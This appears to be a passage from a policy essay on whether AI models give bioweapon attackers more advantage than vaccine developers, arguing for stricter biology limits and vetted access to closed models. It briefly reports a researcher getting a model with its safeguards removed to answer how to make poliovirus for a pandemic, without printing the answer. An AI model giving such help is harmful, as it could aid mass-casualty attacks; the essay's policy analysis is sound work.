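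The same AI model can save an attacker more time than it saves defenders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker needs six months to design a virus and one month to make it, while a vaccine takes one month to design and eleven months to put through trials and manufacture. If AI halves the design time on both sides, the attacker saves three months and the defenders save only two weeks, because AI hasn't sped up the trials or the factories.

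The risk may be smaller in practice. An attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill that a model can't supply, and companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Better outbreak monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment would also help against a new virus. There is also little evidence so far that models without safeguards would be useful to an attacker. MacCarthy cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but that doesn't show its instructions would work.

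The concern is still serious enough to justify a stricter limit in biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Open models are probably not far behind.

Such a limit would also hinder defenders less than a limit on hacking would. Any company with a website may suddenly need to investigate a break-in, while most people who develop vaccines work for universities, drug companies and public health agencies. Most vaccine developers could get vetted access to a closed model, while everyone else could download a filtered one.
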